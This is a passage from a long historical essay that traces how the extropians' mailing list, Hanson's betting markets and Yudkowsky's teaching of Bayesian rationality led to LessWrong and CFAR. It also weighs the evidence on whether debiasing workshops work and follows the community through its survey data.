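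Medical expertise did not help either. Tversky and Kahneman gave practising physicians five similar problems about patients' symptoms, and on average 91% of them committed the fallacy. Nearly all of those questioned afterwards said they had understood the task as intended.

Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and gave the higher figure. A detailed story sounds more likely than a bare claim, so Yudkowsky asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. The same question applies to his own argument about AI, which has five main premises. A reader who finds each one persuasive may still overestimate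 the chance that all five are true. Someone who shares his fears can reply that disaster could come about in many ways, and that the chance of at least one happening is higher than the chance of any particular one.

### What a positive mammogram means

*An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, on the website Read the Sequences, is an abridged version of a lesson Yudkowsky wrote in 2003, three years before Overcoming Bias began. It starts by asking how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive at a routine screening at age forty. Of the women screened at that age, 1% have the disease. The test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't.

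Most doctors in the studies Yudkowsky cites answered 70% to 80%, and only about 15% of the doctors answered correctly. The calculation is easier with numbers of people than with percentages.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 80 | 950 | 1,030 |
| Negative test | 20 | 8,950 | 8,970 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women who test positive, 80 have cancer, which is about 7.8%. Healthy women are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more positive results than the disease does. The doctors had confused the share of women with cancer who test positive, which is 80%, with the share of women with positive tests who have cancer, which is what a patient with a positive result needs to know.

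Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind the table. It multiplies the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by the claim's probability beforehand, called the prior, then divides by the total probability of the evidence. In this case, the result is (0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99), or 0.078.

The positive test is still strong evidence, since it raises the probability of cancer almost eightfold. If all 1,030 women took a second test whose errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 64 of the 80 sick women and 91 of the 950 healthy ones would test positive again. The chance of cancer for a woman with two positive tests would then be 64 in 155, or 41%. But if only one woman in a million had the disease, a woman who tested positive once would have only about a 1 in 120,000 chance of having it. Yudkowsky's general point was that new evidence should adjust an existing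 belief, not replace it.

This works well for screening because researchers can count how many women have cancer, but they have no similar count for estimating the chance that AI will overtake humanity within days. Yudkowsky jokes in the essay that scientists set their priors by annual vote, then says seriously that a prior can be right or wrong like any other estimate. But the theorem only helps people stay consistent and doesn't supply their priors, so when an event has no precedent, two people can both apply it correctly and still disagree because they started with different priors.

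When researchers presented the problem in numbers of women, as in the table, 46% of the doctors got it right, which roughly tripled the success rate without teaching them anything. This suggests that changing how people receive information can reduce bias more effectively than trying to improve the people themselves.

### Hanson's remedy: make people bet

Hanson wanted to change the conditions under which people form opinions on a much larger scale. According to his bibliography, *Idea Futures Publications*, he had a version of the proposal in March 1989 and published it in issue 8 of *Extropy* in 1992. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academic institutions tend to reward "being popular, rather than being right". Experts who make vague or fashionable claims rarely lose anything when they are wrong.

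In his *Extropy* article *Idea Futures*, Hanson also blamed "standard human biases", such as wishful thinking, overconfidence and a reluctance to change one's mind. He cited "Kah", almost certainly short for Kahneman. More's reading lists had left out this research, but at least one contributor to the magazine was using it 14 years before Overcoming Bias. This is good evidence that an interest in cognitive bias reached the blog partly through someone from the extropians' circle, though Hanson had got it from psychology, not extropian doctrine.

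The proposal uses a contract such as a coupon worth $1 if a person lands on Mars by 2020 and nothing otherwise. If the coupon trades at 23 cents, the market's estimate of the chance of a landing is about 23%. A trader who believes the true chance is 40% expects a coupon to pay 40 cents on average, so she expects a profit of 17 cents from buying one at 23 cents. Her purchases push the price up towards her estimate. A trader who thinks 23% is too high sells, which pushes the price down. People who know nothing about the subject have a reason to stay out, because they will tend to lose money to better-informed traders.

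The bank that issues the coupons takes no risk. It sells them in pairs for $1, one that pays $1 if the claim is true and one that pays $1 if it is false, so it always holds the dollar it will owe. Holders also earn interest. Without it, coupon prices would make distant claims look less likely than they are, because buyers could have earned a return on their money elsewhere. At 7% a year, $1 in twenty years is worth about 26 cents today, so even a coupon certain to pay would trade at about that price.

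Hanson illustrated the system with a story about Pat, an unpromising physics student who believes that crystals can detect neutrinos (particles that pass through almost everything). A famous professor dismisses Pat's calculations because of some irrelevant mistakes. Pat opens a market on the claim at odds of 30%. By the late 1990s, a senator notices that the odds are still at 15% and asks why nobody is testing the idea. Federal funding agencies, anxious to avoid a confrontation, prod Pat's university into quietly betting against the claim, which drives the odds down to 2%. The university's money attracts speculators, who hire students to check the calculations. The professor publishes a paper against the idea, which intimidates the speculators, but another student overhears that one of its equations is only a rough approximation, redoes the calculation and gets a different result. Experiments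 eventually prove Pat right. Pat makes $700,000 on a stake of $20,000 but still cannot get an academic job.

In the story, Hanson answers the worry that rich people could buy whatever odds they liked. He argues that anyone who pushes a price away from the truth is offering money to whoever can correct it. This argument is sound if enough informed traders have enough money and somebody will eventually settle the question, and Hanson wrote the story so that both conditions were met. He expected trouble with claims that are costly to judge, excite strong emotions or attract few traders, and he proposed fees for judges and a lottery to pay for expensive verdicts.

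Betting markets, Hanson's remedy, could not estimate the risk that most worried Yudkowsky, which was that AI would kill everyone. A coupon that paid out in that event would be worth almost nothing however great the danger, because nobody would be alive to collect. Markets could still cover earlier signs of trouble, such as how well AI systems perform on a certain date.

American law banned most such gambling, so the coupons printed with Hanson's article were void. In 1995 a group of programmers in Calgary built a web version that used play money. One of them was David McFadzean, who later played a gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's AI-box game. The group presented it at the second Extro conference and won a prize at Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of electronic art. In 2000 Hanson proposed "futarchy", a form of government in which voters choose the goals and markets predict which policies would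 achieve them. Traders would bet on what national welfare would be if a law passed and if it did not, and the government would choose the option with the higher price. However, these prices may reflect the circumstances in which a law passes as well as its effects. A rescue package could look harmful only because governments adopt rescue packages in bad years.

Hanson also worked on the Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would have bet on political events in the Middle East. The Pentagon dropped it in 2003 after senators denounced it as gambling on terrorism. Companies such as Kalshi and Polymarket have since built large real-money markets, but most of the trading is on elections, sport and the news. Hanson had most wanted markets on disputed questions in science and public policy.

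### Yudkowsky's remedy: train the person

A market can produce a good estimate even if every trader remains biased. Yudkowsky wanted people to reason well on their own, including on questions that no market would settle. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote hundreds of posts, now called the Sequences, which explain how to weigh evidence and notice one's own errors.

Yudkowsky often taught that no observation can support an explanation that can accommodate any result. This follows from Bayes' theorem, because such an explanation gives no reason to expect one result over another. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning things. When they found that some metals gained weight on burning, a few suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Yudkowsky urged readers to ask what each belief led them to expect, and to drop it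 if the answer was nothing.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* used fiction to teach some of the same material. Harry, whom an Oxford professor has brought up as a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. On the train to school he gives Hermione a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. She must work out the secret rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow by proposing other triples and hearing whether they fit. Like most people, she tries only triples that agree with her guess, hears "yes" each time and becomes confident of a rule that is too narrow. The real rule is any three numbers in increasing order, which she could have discovered only by trying a triple she expected to fail.

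The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) moved the training from writing to four-day workshops. A contributor to *we run the center for applied rationality ama happening now* recalls that the first workshops worked only for people who had already read the Sequences. By the end of 2013, participants included a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher. Some exercises were simple, such as spending five minutes by the clock on a problem before calling it impossible, or imagining a plan failing and noticing whether the failure felt surprising. In "double crux", two people who disagree look for a fact that would change both their minds.

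An earlier movement had similar ambitions. Alfred Korzybski, a Polish nobleman injured in the First World War, concluded that science was progressing much faster than law and politics, and that the growing strain between them caused wars and revolutions. In *Manhood of Humanity* (1921) he called for social institutions that could learn as quickly as engineers did. Students of his later system, General Semantics, practised adding numbers and dates to names to distinguish one politician from another, or Smith in 1920 from Smith in 1940. The exercise was meant to make them react to the individual case rather than the label.

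Korzybski and Yudkowsky both feared a man-made catastrophe and hoped that better habits of thought would help to prevent it. Both also reached many people through popular fiction. In Korzybski's case this was *The World of Null-A*, which the novelist A. E. van Vogt built around his ideas. Rationalists still use Korzybski's phrase "the map is not the territory". In 1995 Max More had recommended General Semantics to extropians, so the phrase could have reached LessWrong through them. But van Vogt's fans and popular books on language had already made it widely known, so its use on LessWrong is weak evidence that it came from the extropians. General Semantics lacked a set of specific errors of known size, which Kahneman and Tversky later supplied. Without one, Korzybski could not easily show that his training reduced anybody's mistakes, and the movement dwindled in the decades after his death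 in 1950.

### Was rationality a way to recruit?

In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky confirmed that he had turned to teaching rationality because he had struggled to get people involved in AI safety. He thought people would not choose that work over a charity for sick kittens unless they understood, for example, scope insensitivity. This is the tendency to care about as much for a small number of victims as for a large one. In a standard example, people offered $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and only $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky also said that the Singularity Institute had been growing faster and attracting more interesting people since he had started teaching the basics.

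Critics conclude that the rationality training was a recruiting device. This could mean only that the teachers hoped good reasoners would come to share their concern, as they openly did. It could also mean that they chose what to teach by how well it won people over. That would be a more serious fault, because students would leave with stronger convictions but no better judgement, and would believe they had reached those convictions by reasoning.

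CFAR began with what it called a "cause-neutral" mission, meaning that it would help people think better whatever problem they cared about. By 2015, however, it was looking for a product that would "more directly justify CFAR's claim to be an effective altruist project", as CFAR put it. In December 2016 it announced a focus on AI safety. Its slogan, in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". A Brier score measures the error in probability forecasts, so CFAR meant that it would make people more accurate and not just spread a message. (A reader pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so the slogan had it backwards.)

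Some supporters were unhappy. One donor argued that people who work and socialise with others worried about AI would be tempted to teach only the methods that led to the same worry. A former participant said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which shared its offices. In the discussion started by Zolayvar (2016), *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, CFAR's co-founder Anna Salamon tried to define the aim as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but admitted that she had not yet found a clear way to say it.

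Six years later, Salamon provided the best evidence for the more serious charge. In *Comment reply* (2022), which she labelled personal guesswork, she wrote that CFAR ran its "AI risk for computer scientists" workshops from 2018 to 2020 partly to help MIRI recruit. Since MIRI kept much of its research secret, she wanted participants to judge its quality from the people they met. She therefore avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, often kept quiet about views that differed from MIRI's, and chose classes partly to make the staff look competent.

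Salamon's account of an exercise called "internal double crux" shows how persuasion could replace reasoning without anyone intending it. In the exercise, a person holds a conversation between what they believe in the abstract and what they expect in their gut, until the two agree. Salamon based it on how mathematicians reread a proof until the result seems obvious, and she meant it to improve reasoning. But she gave it a prominent place in the AI workshops largely because people who did it often came to take AI risk seriously. She now suspects it helped people talk themselves into things. One man, burnt out by AI safety work, used it with her to settle his doubts, returned to the work and burnt out again about a year later.

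Salamon had little reason to invent a story that reflects badly on her, so her account deserves considerable weight as evidence about the workshops she ran. It is much weaker evidence about the blogs, because most readers of the Sequences never met a recruiter and could use the methods against the author. Hanson, who knew the research on bias as well as anyone on the site, remained unconvinced that one AI would suddenly overtake the world. Several people who replied to Salamon thought she had been too harsh. One said that CFAR had gone quite far, and another said the workshops had lastingly increased their sense of control over their life. Salamon agreed that CFAR had done some good and listed several classes she still thought useful.

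She also gave a more general explanation for CFAR's limited progress. Teachers can easily see whether a class enjoyed a lesson, but finding out whether a thinking technique helps someone solve a difficult problem is hard and may take years. Teachers who respond to what they can see will therefore gradually get better at pleasing students. Concern about AI did not correct this, because nobody could quickly tell whether a technique was making the world safer.

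### Does the training work?

CFAR tried to measure its results. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* followed people who attended its workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 who filled in a survey shortly before the workshop, 135 filled in another about a year later. The table gives some of the changes, measured in standard deviations, which show how much participants differed from one another at the start. An increase of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

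| Outcome | Change | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated approach to planning and finishing projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people pick up a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Correct answers to a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
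| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 | No |

The only usable test of reasoning was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The correct answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

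Before the workshop 34% got this right, and afterwards 43% did. Keys gave the puzzle to half of the participants before and the other half after, so that nobody would see it twice, but this left only about 60 people in each group. With groups that small, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 26. CFAR would have needed more than 400 people in each group to detect a change of this size reliably. Keys also tested whether participants were overconfident, and whether they were swayed by an irrelevant number or by the form of a question. The groups were too small to detect any of these three biases in the participants, so the study could not show whether the workshops reduced them.

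The study therefore gives no good evidence that the workshops reduce bias, though it does not show that they fail to. The improvements that stood out were all reported by participants themselves to CFAR, the organisation that had taught them. Some of the questions were about habits that CFAR recommends, such as thinking about obstacles in advance, so graduates knew which answer counted as good.

The study also had no control group, because Keys thought it too costly to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. Without one, it is hard to rule out that people signed up at a low point in their lives and would have recovered anyway. Keys found that people who answered after a longer interval had not improved more, which is evidence against steady growth unrelated to the workshop. But people recovering from a bad patch might have done so within six months, before the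 earliest follow-up. Keys also considered the pessimistic assumption that people who never answered the second survey had not changed at all, which would shrink every effect by about a third.

In 2012 CFAR had run a small trial that randomly assigned some applicants to a workshop or a waiting group. Keys reported that the later study agreed with the trial on two personality measures, emotional stability and confidence in solving problems. But CFAR had not published the trial's full results, which annoyed at least one member of the waiting group. CFAR's staff said they had thought the trial was too small to be informative, but admitted they should have written it up.

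Other researchers' experiments on debiasing in general have been somewhat more encouraging. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had volunteers either play a computer game or watch a video about several biases. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced their errors by roughly a third at first and by roughly a quarter at least two months later. However, the tests resembled the training. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested the game in a more realistic setting. Business students played it at different times, and those who had already played were less likely to make a biased decision in a case study that nobody had told them was a test.

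Such evidence is still scarce. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed the research and found only twelve adequate studies that had followed people for at least two weeks, and only one that tested whether the benefit carried over to a different kind of task. They concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that training substantially improves real-life decisions.

Even successful training could do harm if it removed the wrong bias. One person who replied to Salamon gave the example of someone who underestimates how long projects will take but also undervalues rewards in the distant future. Their optimism leads them to start worthwhile projects that their impatience would otherwise have ruled out. If a teacher corrects only the optimism, the person may give up on those projects. To know whether a correction helps, researchers have to look at people's decisions as well as their scores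 on a test of bias.

Forecasting tournaments come closest to this standard, because they score people on real events. From 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, asked thousands of volunteers to forecast events in world politics. It gave some of them, chosen at random, about an hour of training in probability and common biases. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that the trained volunteers were 6% to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones in each of the four years. This supports Yudkowsky's belief that people can learn to judge better. But the project's largest gains came from picking the best forecasters and combining many people's estimates by formula, which is closer to Hanson's idea that good institutions can make up for the faults of individuals.

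CFAR stopped its regular workshops in 2022. By then Salamon wanted any future workshops to focus participants on the outside world instead of on reshaping their own minds. CFAR held its first workshop in a new style in November 2025 and planned another near Austin, Texas, for January 2026. Davis_Kingsley and pregreene then announced one in the San Francisco Bay Area for autumn 2026 in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*.

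## Which people and habits passed from one group to the next

Writers who trace the rationalists to the extropians often do it by listing famous subscribers. *A Double Feature on the Extropians* (2023) names Yudkowsky, Hanson, Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and three men suspected of being Satoshi Nakamoto: Finney, Dai and Szabo. In a comment on Roots of Progress, Max More gave a similar list and added the novelist Charles Stross, who took ideas for *Accelerando* from years of reading the extropians' messages. But such lists include only people who became well known, so they are poor evidence of what the typical extropian was like.

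### How many extropians there were

The public archive of the extropians' mailing list holds about 130,000 messages by roughly 2,000 authors, sent between 1996 and 2003. The eight people named above would make up 0.4% of those authors, and not all eight became rationalists. Even if a hundred more of them had moved to LessWrong, about 95% would not have. Many stayed on the list. After technical trouble it moved to a new platform, and a subscriber who saw the move remembers that most of the frequent posters kept posting there. The old and new archives together contain about 256,000 messages.

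Nobody seems to have matched the 2,000 authors with LessWrong's users. Matching them would be difficult because many people use pseudonyms on LessWrong, and an extropian who wrote from two addresses may count as two authors. Many of the 2,000 probably wrote only once or twice. On the cypherpunks' list, about a fifth of the known contributors wrote most of the messages. If the extropians' list was similar, it had about 400 regulars, which would be a fairer number to compare with the few famous people.

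In the discussion of *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Dai explained that he had put a copy of the archive online because the original site blocked search engines. The archive is missing about the first five years of the list, and some of its dates are wrong. The index to *Extropians*, a folder of 1,633 messages, runs from July 1996 to February 2036.

Among the early rationalist writers, the share of extropians was much larger. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Finney alone accounted for three of the roughly 21 contributors to Overcoming Bias. Former extropians must have been rare among the blogs' readers, however. *Survey Results*, an analysis of LessWrong's first survey in 2009, reports that the 166 respondents had a median age of 25, so a typical respondent was about 12 at the start of the archive. On average, respondents had been in the community for 13.6 months.

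### The overlap with the cypherpunks

In Keep and Douglas, in *The Origin of Tech Species*, Elmo Keep claims that the cypherpunks' and extropians' lists had a "very significant overlap". In 1993 this was a reasonable description. That September a subscriber named Richard Kennaway was about to use a command that hid tedious threads on the extropians' list when he realised that he was reading the cypherpunks' list. (A computer scientist of the same name later became a regular on LessWrong.)

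Ray Cromwell, who had helped write the extropians' list software and also read the cypherpunks' list, described a plan to charge subscribers $5 to $10 a year. They would receive electronic money to pay digital postage on their messages and to trade among themselves. A system like Chaum's would stop the list's managers from seeing who paid whom. If the cypherpunks adopted the software, people could spend the money on either list. Though only an idea, the plan shows how closely some members' projects were connected.

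The connection soon weakened. May recalled in January 1996 that the extropians' list had been busier than the cypherpunks' for most of 1993. Its managers even tried to limit how many messages each person could post. By early 1994 he and Metzger had left it. In June 1994, NetSurfer (1994) forwarded the list's weekly statistics to the cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, joking that the list had "quieted down" since May's departure. The statistics showed 24 messages from 21 people. By 1996 May had heard secondhand that the list was down to less than one message a day.

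The extropians' list then revived, and its archive averages about 45 messages a day for 1996 to 2003. *PSA* puts the cypherpunks' archive at about 122,500 messages between April 1993 and August 2002, an average of 36 a day. The revival matters because Yudkowsky and Dai were active on the extropians' list in the late 1990s, after the number of people reading both lists had shrunk to what May guessed was about a dozen.

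The cypherpunks and extropians mixed most in the early 1990s, and the rationalists' founders came from the extropians' list several years later, so it is misleading to treat the two lists as a single community that became the rationalists. A few people could still bring cypherpunk ideas to the rationalists, most clearly Finney and Dai.

### Six careers

The table shows dated evidence for six people who connect the extropians to the rationalists or to the institutions around them.

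| Person | Among the extropians | Among or near the rationalists |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Published in *Extropy* in 1992 | Started Overcoming Bias in 2006 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Debated the singularity with More and Hanson in 1998 | Wrote for Overcoming Bias, then founded LessWrong in 2009 |
| Hal Finney | Published in *Extropy* in 1993 | Contributed to Overcoming Bias from its early days and to LessWrong in 2009 |
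| Wei Dai | Started threads on the list from 1997 to 2003 | Has written on LessWrong since April 2009 |
| Nick Bostrom | Wrote to the list in 1996 | Founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 |
| Anders Sandberg | Discussed Vinge's singularity in *Extropy*'s web edition in 1998 | Joined Bostrom's institute in 2006 |

Dai's career is the easiest to follow. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records 22 threads he started on the extropians' list, 14 on SL4 between 2002 and 2008, and 24 posts on LessWrong in 2009 alone. It understates his activity because it mainly counts discussions he began, and it omits, for example, a reply he sent to Finney on the extropians' list in May 2002. Its summary also gives 1996 as the end of his time with the cypherpunks, although the cypherpunk entries below it continue to his announcement of b-money in November 1998.

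One of Dai's interests can be traced from the extropians to LessWrong. His first listed thread for the extropians, in September 1997, was about probability when people can be copied. The following January he invited them to a new mailing list called everything-list, where he spent a decade on related puzzles about probability and choice. In August 2009 his LessWrong post "Towards a New Decision Theory" introduced what became updateless decision theory. The ideas developed on everything-list, which was neither extropian nor rationalist, but Dai had invited the extropians to join it and later told its members about LessWrong.

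A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows how the theory works. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Someone who considers only the present situation will refuse, since paying can no longer bring any reward. Under Dai's theory, you instead follow the policy that would have been best before the toss. A policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, so under the theory you pay. Of the 124 people who answered this question in LessWrong's first survey, 53 said they would pay.

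Dai also used the site to question its founder's plans. In 2012 he asked whether people should work on security instead of Friendly AI, and how LessWrong could attract "more and better" contrarians. The second question drew 328 comments. Dai's home page lists his LessWrong posts alongside his work on decision theory and AI safety, and has a separate heading for "other places I used to hang out".

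Finney wrote two articles for *Extropy*, by Reboil's count. On the list in 1998, he discussed the popular comparison that posthumans would be to people as people are to insects. He pointed out that if this was right, people could no more understand posthumans than an insect could understand human society. In March 2007 he argued on Overcoming Bias that people should usually accept the majority view on questions of fact. This was almost the opposite of thinking for oneself, which was what More had meant by rationality, so Finney did not bring that part of extropian philosophy with him.

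Finney belonged to the cypherpunks, the extropians and the rationalists, but he had little time to influence LessWrong. In October 2009, when the site was still new, he told readers in a post called "Dying Outside" that he had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. He hoped to live on with a ventilator and keep writing software. He died in August 2014, and Alcor preserved his body.

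Bostrom and Sandberg took a more academic route. Keep emphasises Bostrom's move from the extropians' list to the World Transhumanist Association and then to university institutes. His Future of Humanity Institute initially sponsored the blog Overcoming Bias, and he sometimes wrote for it. In January 2009 he proposed there that someone unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, ran the *Transhuman Page* in the 1990s. He and Bostrom wrote a 2008 study of what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer. Both men were important in the intellectual circles around the rationalists, but neither ran the rationalists' blogs.

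Hanson and Yudkowsky had the greatest effect because they decided what the blogs would be about. If they had never met on the extropians' list, Overcoming Bias might still have existed as an economist's blog about bias, but it probably would not have hosted a long debate on superhuman AI. Although they were only two of 2,000 subscribers, a new movement depends more on who founds it than on what the average subscriber does later.

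### Gordon Worley's recollection

Gordon Worley, a less famous subscriber, followed much the same path. He joined the extropians' list in the late 1990s, probably after following a link from the technology site Slashdot. He then joined SL4 and later its chat room. The chat died down, and the community seemed to be in a lull until Overcoming Bias began. He read LessWrong from its early days and later moved to Berkeley, where he lived in a group house with Michael Anissimov, another SL4 veteran. He volunteered for a study of CFAR's workshops and was assigned to the control group.

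Worley's story shows that ordinary subscribers could experience the lists and blogs as one continuous community. But he wrote it more than twenty years after the events began, and he admits that he is unsure of some dates and of who was on which list. He remembers Yudkowsky arguing on SL4 that superhuman AI was dangerous by default. Yudkowsky did argue this in later years, but when SL4 opened in February 2000, he still wanted to build such an AI as soon as possible. Worley seems to have merged the two periods in his memory.

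Worley also says that his Bayesian reasoning frustrated Yudkowsky so much that Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem. This memory has better support because it fits LessWrong's account of Yudkowsky's failed lessons on SL4, though Worley may exaggerate his own part. A more serious limitation is that accounts like his make the path from the extropians to LessWrong look more common than it was, because people who left the extropians and never looked at LessWrong had no reason to write a memoir for its readers.

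### How the readers changed

LessWrong's surveys show how the community changed once its founders attracted a larger audience. They are voluntary, so they describe whoever chose to answer.

| | 2009 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 558 | 279 |
| Average age | 27 | 31 | 32 |
| Average time in the community | 1.1 years | 6 years | 6.6 years |
| Libertarian | 45% | 25% | 28% |
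| Liberal | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Signed up for cryonics | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Median estimate that cryonics will work | 10% | 10% | 10% |

*2011 Survey Results* reports that only 302 people, or 28% of respondents, had been in the community since Overcoming Bias. By 2024 that had fallen to 20 people, about 8%. Respondents in 2024 had most often discovered LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (22%), followed by a link from Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten (17%). The published answers do not list the extropians or SL4 separately, so former subscribers to those mailing lists may be counted among the Overcoming Bias readers or under "other".

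The average age of survey respondents also suggests turnover. *2022 Survey Results* reports that it stayed at 27 from 2009 to 2014 and was 28 in 2016. If the same people had kept answering, it would have risen by about seven years. Most early readers must therefore have left or stopped answering, or newcomers must have far outnumbered them. The average later rose to 32, which suggests that fewer young people were replacing those who left.

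Over time, the surveys also reached a smaller and more committed group. Participation fell from more than 3,000 people in 2016 to 279 in 2024, while the share who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences rose from 23% in 2011 to 41% in 2024. Many people in the wider community now read Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, instead of answering LessWrong's survey. The blog's *ACX Survey Results 2025* had 5,975 respondents. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) also invited people who considered themselves only "rationalist adjacent", partly for comparison. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to change, and small differences between years mean little.

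The share of libertarians in the community's surveys has fallen considerably since 2009, when 62 of the 138 people who gave a usable answer were libertarians. Liberals have since become the largest group, and by 2024 another 18% chose "social democrat", a category missing from the 2009 results. One analysis of the surveys found that long-standing members were more likely than newcomers to be libertarian. Its author suspected that this went back to Overcoming Bias, which had many libertarian readers.

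The early libertarianism could have come from the extropians through Hanson, but a blog by an economist would have attracted libertarians anyway. Some readers shared the extropians' arguments. In the discussion of the 2009 results, one defended libertarian research by arguing that "society is too complex for any central authority to administer efficiently". This is close to Hayek's case against planning, which More had applied to technology, but it is also standard in libertarian economics, so the reader may have learned it elsewhere.

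### Cryonics

Cryonics is the best example of an inherited custom, because it is so rare that groups are unlikely to share it by coincidence. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that 47 of 2,565 respondents, or one in 55, had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. It estimates that about 2,500 people had signed up worldwide, or about one person in three million. Programmers and science fiction readers are probably more interested in cryonics than most people, but hardly by enough to explain this difference.

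Interest in cryonics reached the rationalists through Hanson and Yudkowsky, who both came from the extropians and recommended it in public. In a 2009 survey, people who had read more of their posts were more likely to think cryonics would work. The survey's author warned that he had tested a couple of hundred correlations and that some would look significant by chance, but this one fits what else is known about the two writers.

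Most readers never adopted the custom. In 2009, only three people had signed up, while 99 were considering it and 51 had decided against it. In 2016, 252 of 1,766 people called this side of LessWrong's philosophy one of their major frustrations with the site. The share who had signed up rose to 5% by 2023, but this may not reflect growing enthusiasm, since the surveys were by then reaching a more committed group.

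According to *LessWrong and cryonics*, about a sixth of the site's veterans had signed up for cryonics by 2012 and none of the newcomers had, yet the veterans thought it less likely to work. Veterans may have learned to act on ideas with a small chance of a large reward. Another possible explanation is that the paperwork takes time, so people who have wanted to sign up for years are more likely to have done it, even if their confidence has fallen. In 2024, 51 people said they would like to sign up but had not got round to it.

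In *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, some readers discuss whether support for cryonics has become a belief that people repeat without re-examining it. One commenter had written a program to compare the costs and benefits of signing up. According to the program, signing up would not be worthwhile at any age if, by 2030, medicine were extending lives faster than people aged. Such medicine would fulfill the extropians' main hope and remove the need for cryonics.

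### Other habits

The habit of putting numbers on beliefs also clearly passed through Hanson, who had promoted betting markets in *Extropy*. LessWrong's first survey asked readers to guess when Edison patented the light bulb and to say how likely their guess was to be within five years of the right answer. On average they gave themselves a 27% chance, and 30% succeeded. Later respondents did worse. In 2023 they gave themselves a 22% chance of guessing a Mars rover's weight to within 10%, and about 12% managed it. In 2024 they gave themselves a 20% chance of guessing the number of railway stations in Tokyo closely enough, and nobody did. Single questions cannot show whether readers had become worse judges, because some questions are harder than others.

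The extropians were not the only ones with this habit. Psychologists were already measuring how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, and Tetlock's forecasting tournaments later gave rationalists another model. Hanson made betting an important subject on Overcoming Bias, but betting later became popular for several reasons.

The extropians and the LessWrong rationalists were both fond of private vocabulary, but they used mostly different words. The extropian slogan "Best do it so!", which appears in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, comes from the initials of More's five principles of 1995, from Boundless Expansion to Spontaneous Order. The same FAQ covers E-Prime, a form of English without the verb "to be". In LessWrong's 2023 survey, respondents said the lessons they used most were "making beliefs pay rent", which means asking what a belief predicts, and "I notice I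 am confused". "Uploading" and "singularity" survived from the extropians' vocabulary, but they were also common in science fiction.

Pseudonyms are weaker evidence that habits passed from one group to the next. The cypherpunks valued them as protection from the state. Most extropians wrote under their real names, according to Keep and Douglas, and those who chose new ones, such as More, usually did so to announce their ideals. Many LessWrong users have pseudonyms, but so do users of most internet forums. Hanson, Yudkowsky, Dai and Finney could have carried the custom over, but they all wrote under their own names.

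Long written arguments were common on LessWrong, on both older lists, and on much of the early internet. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky did pass from one place to the next, and so did the concern about keeping the quality of discussion high. In 2001 Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, complained that the extropians' list was turning into a chat about current events. The list was about to get a voluntary system for ranking posters, but he expected the worst offenders to ignore a low ranking or be proud of it. LessWrong's founders may have learned from the extropians that an open forum needs some kind of filter, though the site's voting came from Reddit.

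It is hard to tell whether the habit of sharing houses passed from the older groups to the rationalists. The extropians had Nextropia, and Worley moved into a rationalist house with another former SL4 subscriber, so at least one rationalist household included people from an older group. But high rents in the San Francisco Bay Area give young people a good reason to share a house whatever they believe. Shared living was also far from typical among LessWrong's readers. In 2023, 82% of survey respondents had never visited the community in California, and in 2024 only 19% lived with roommates.

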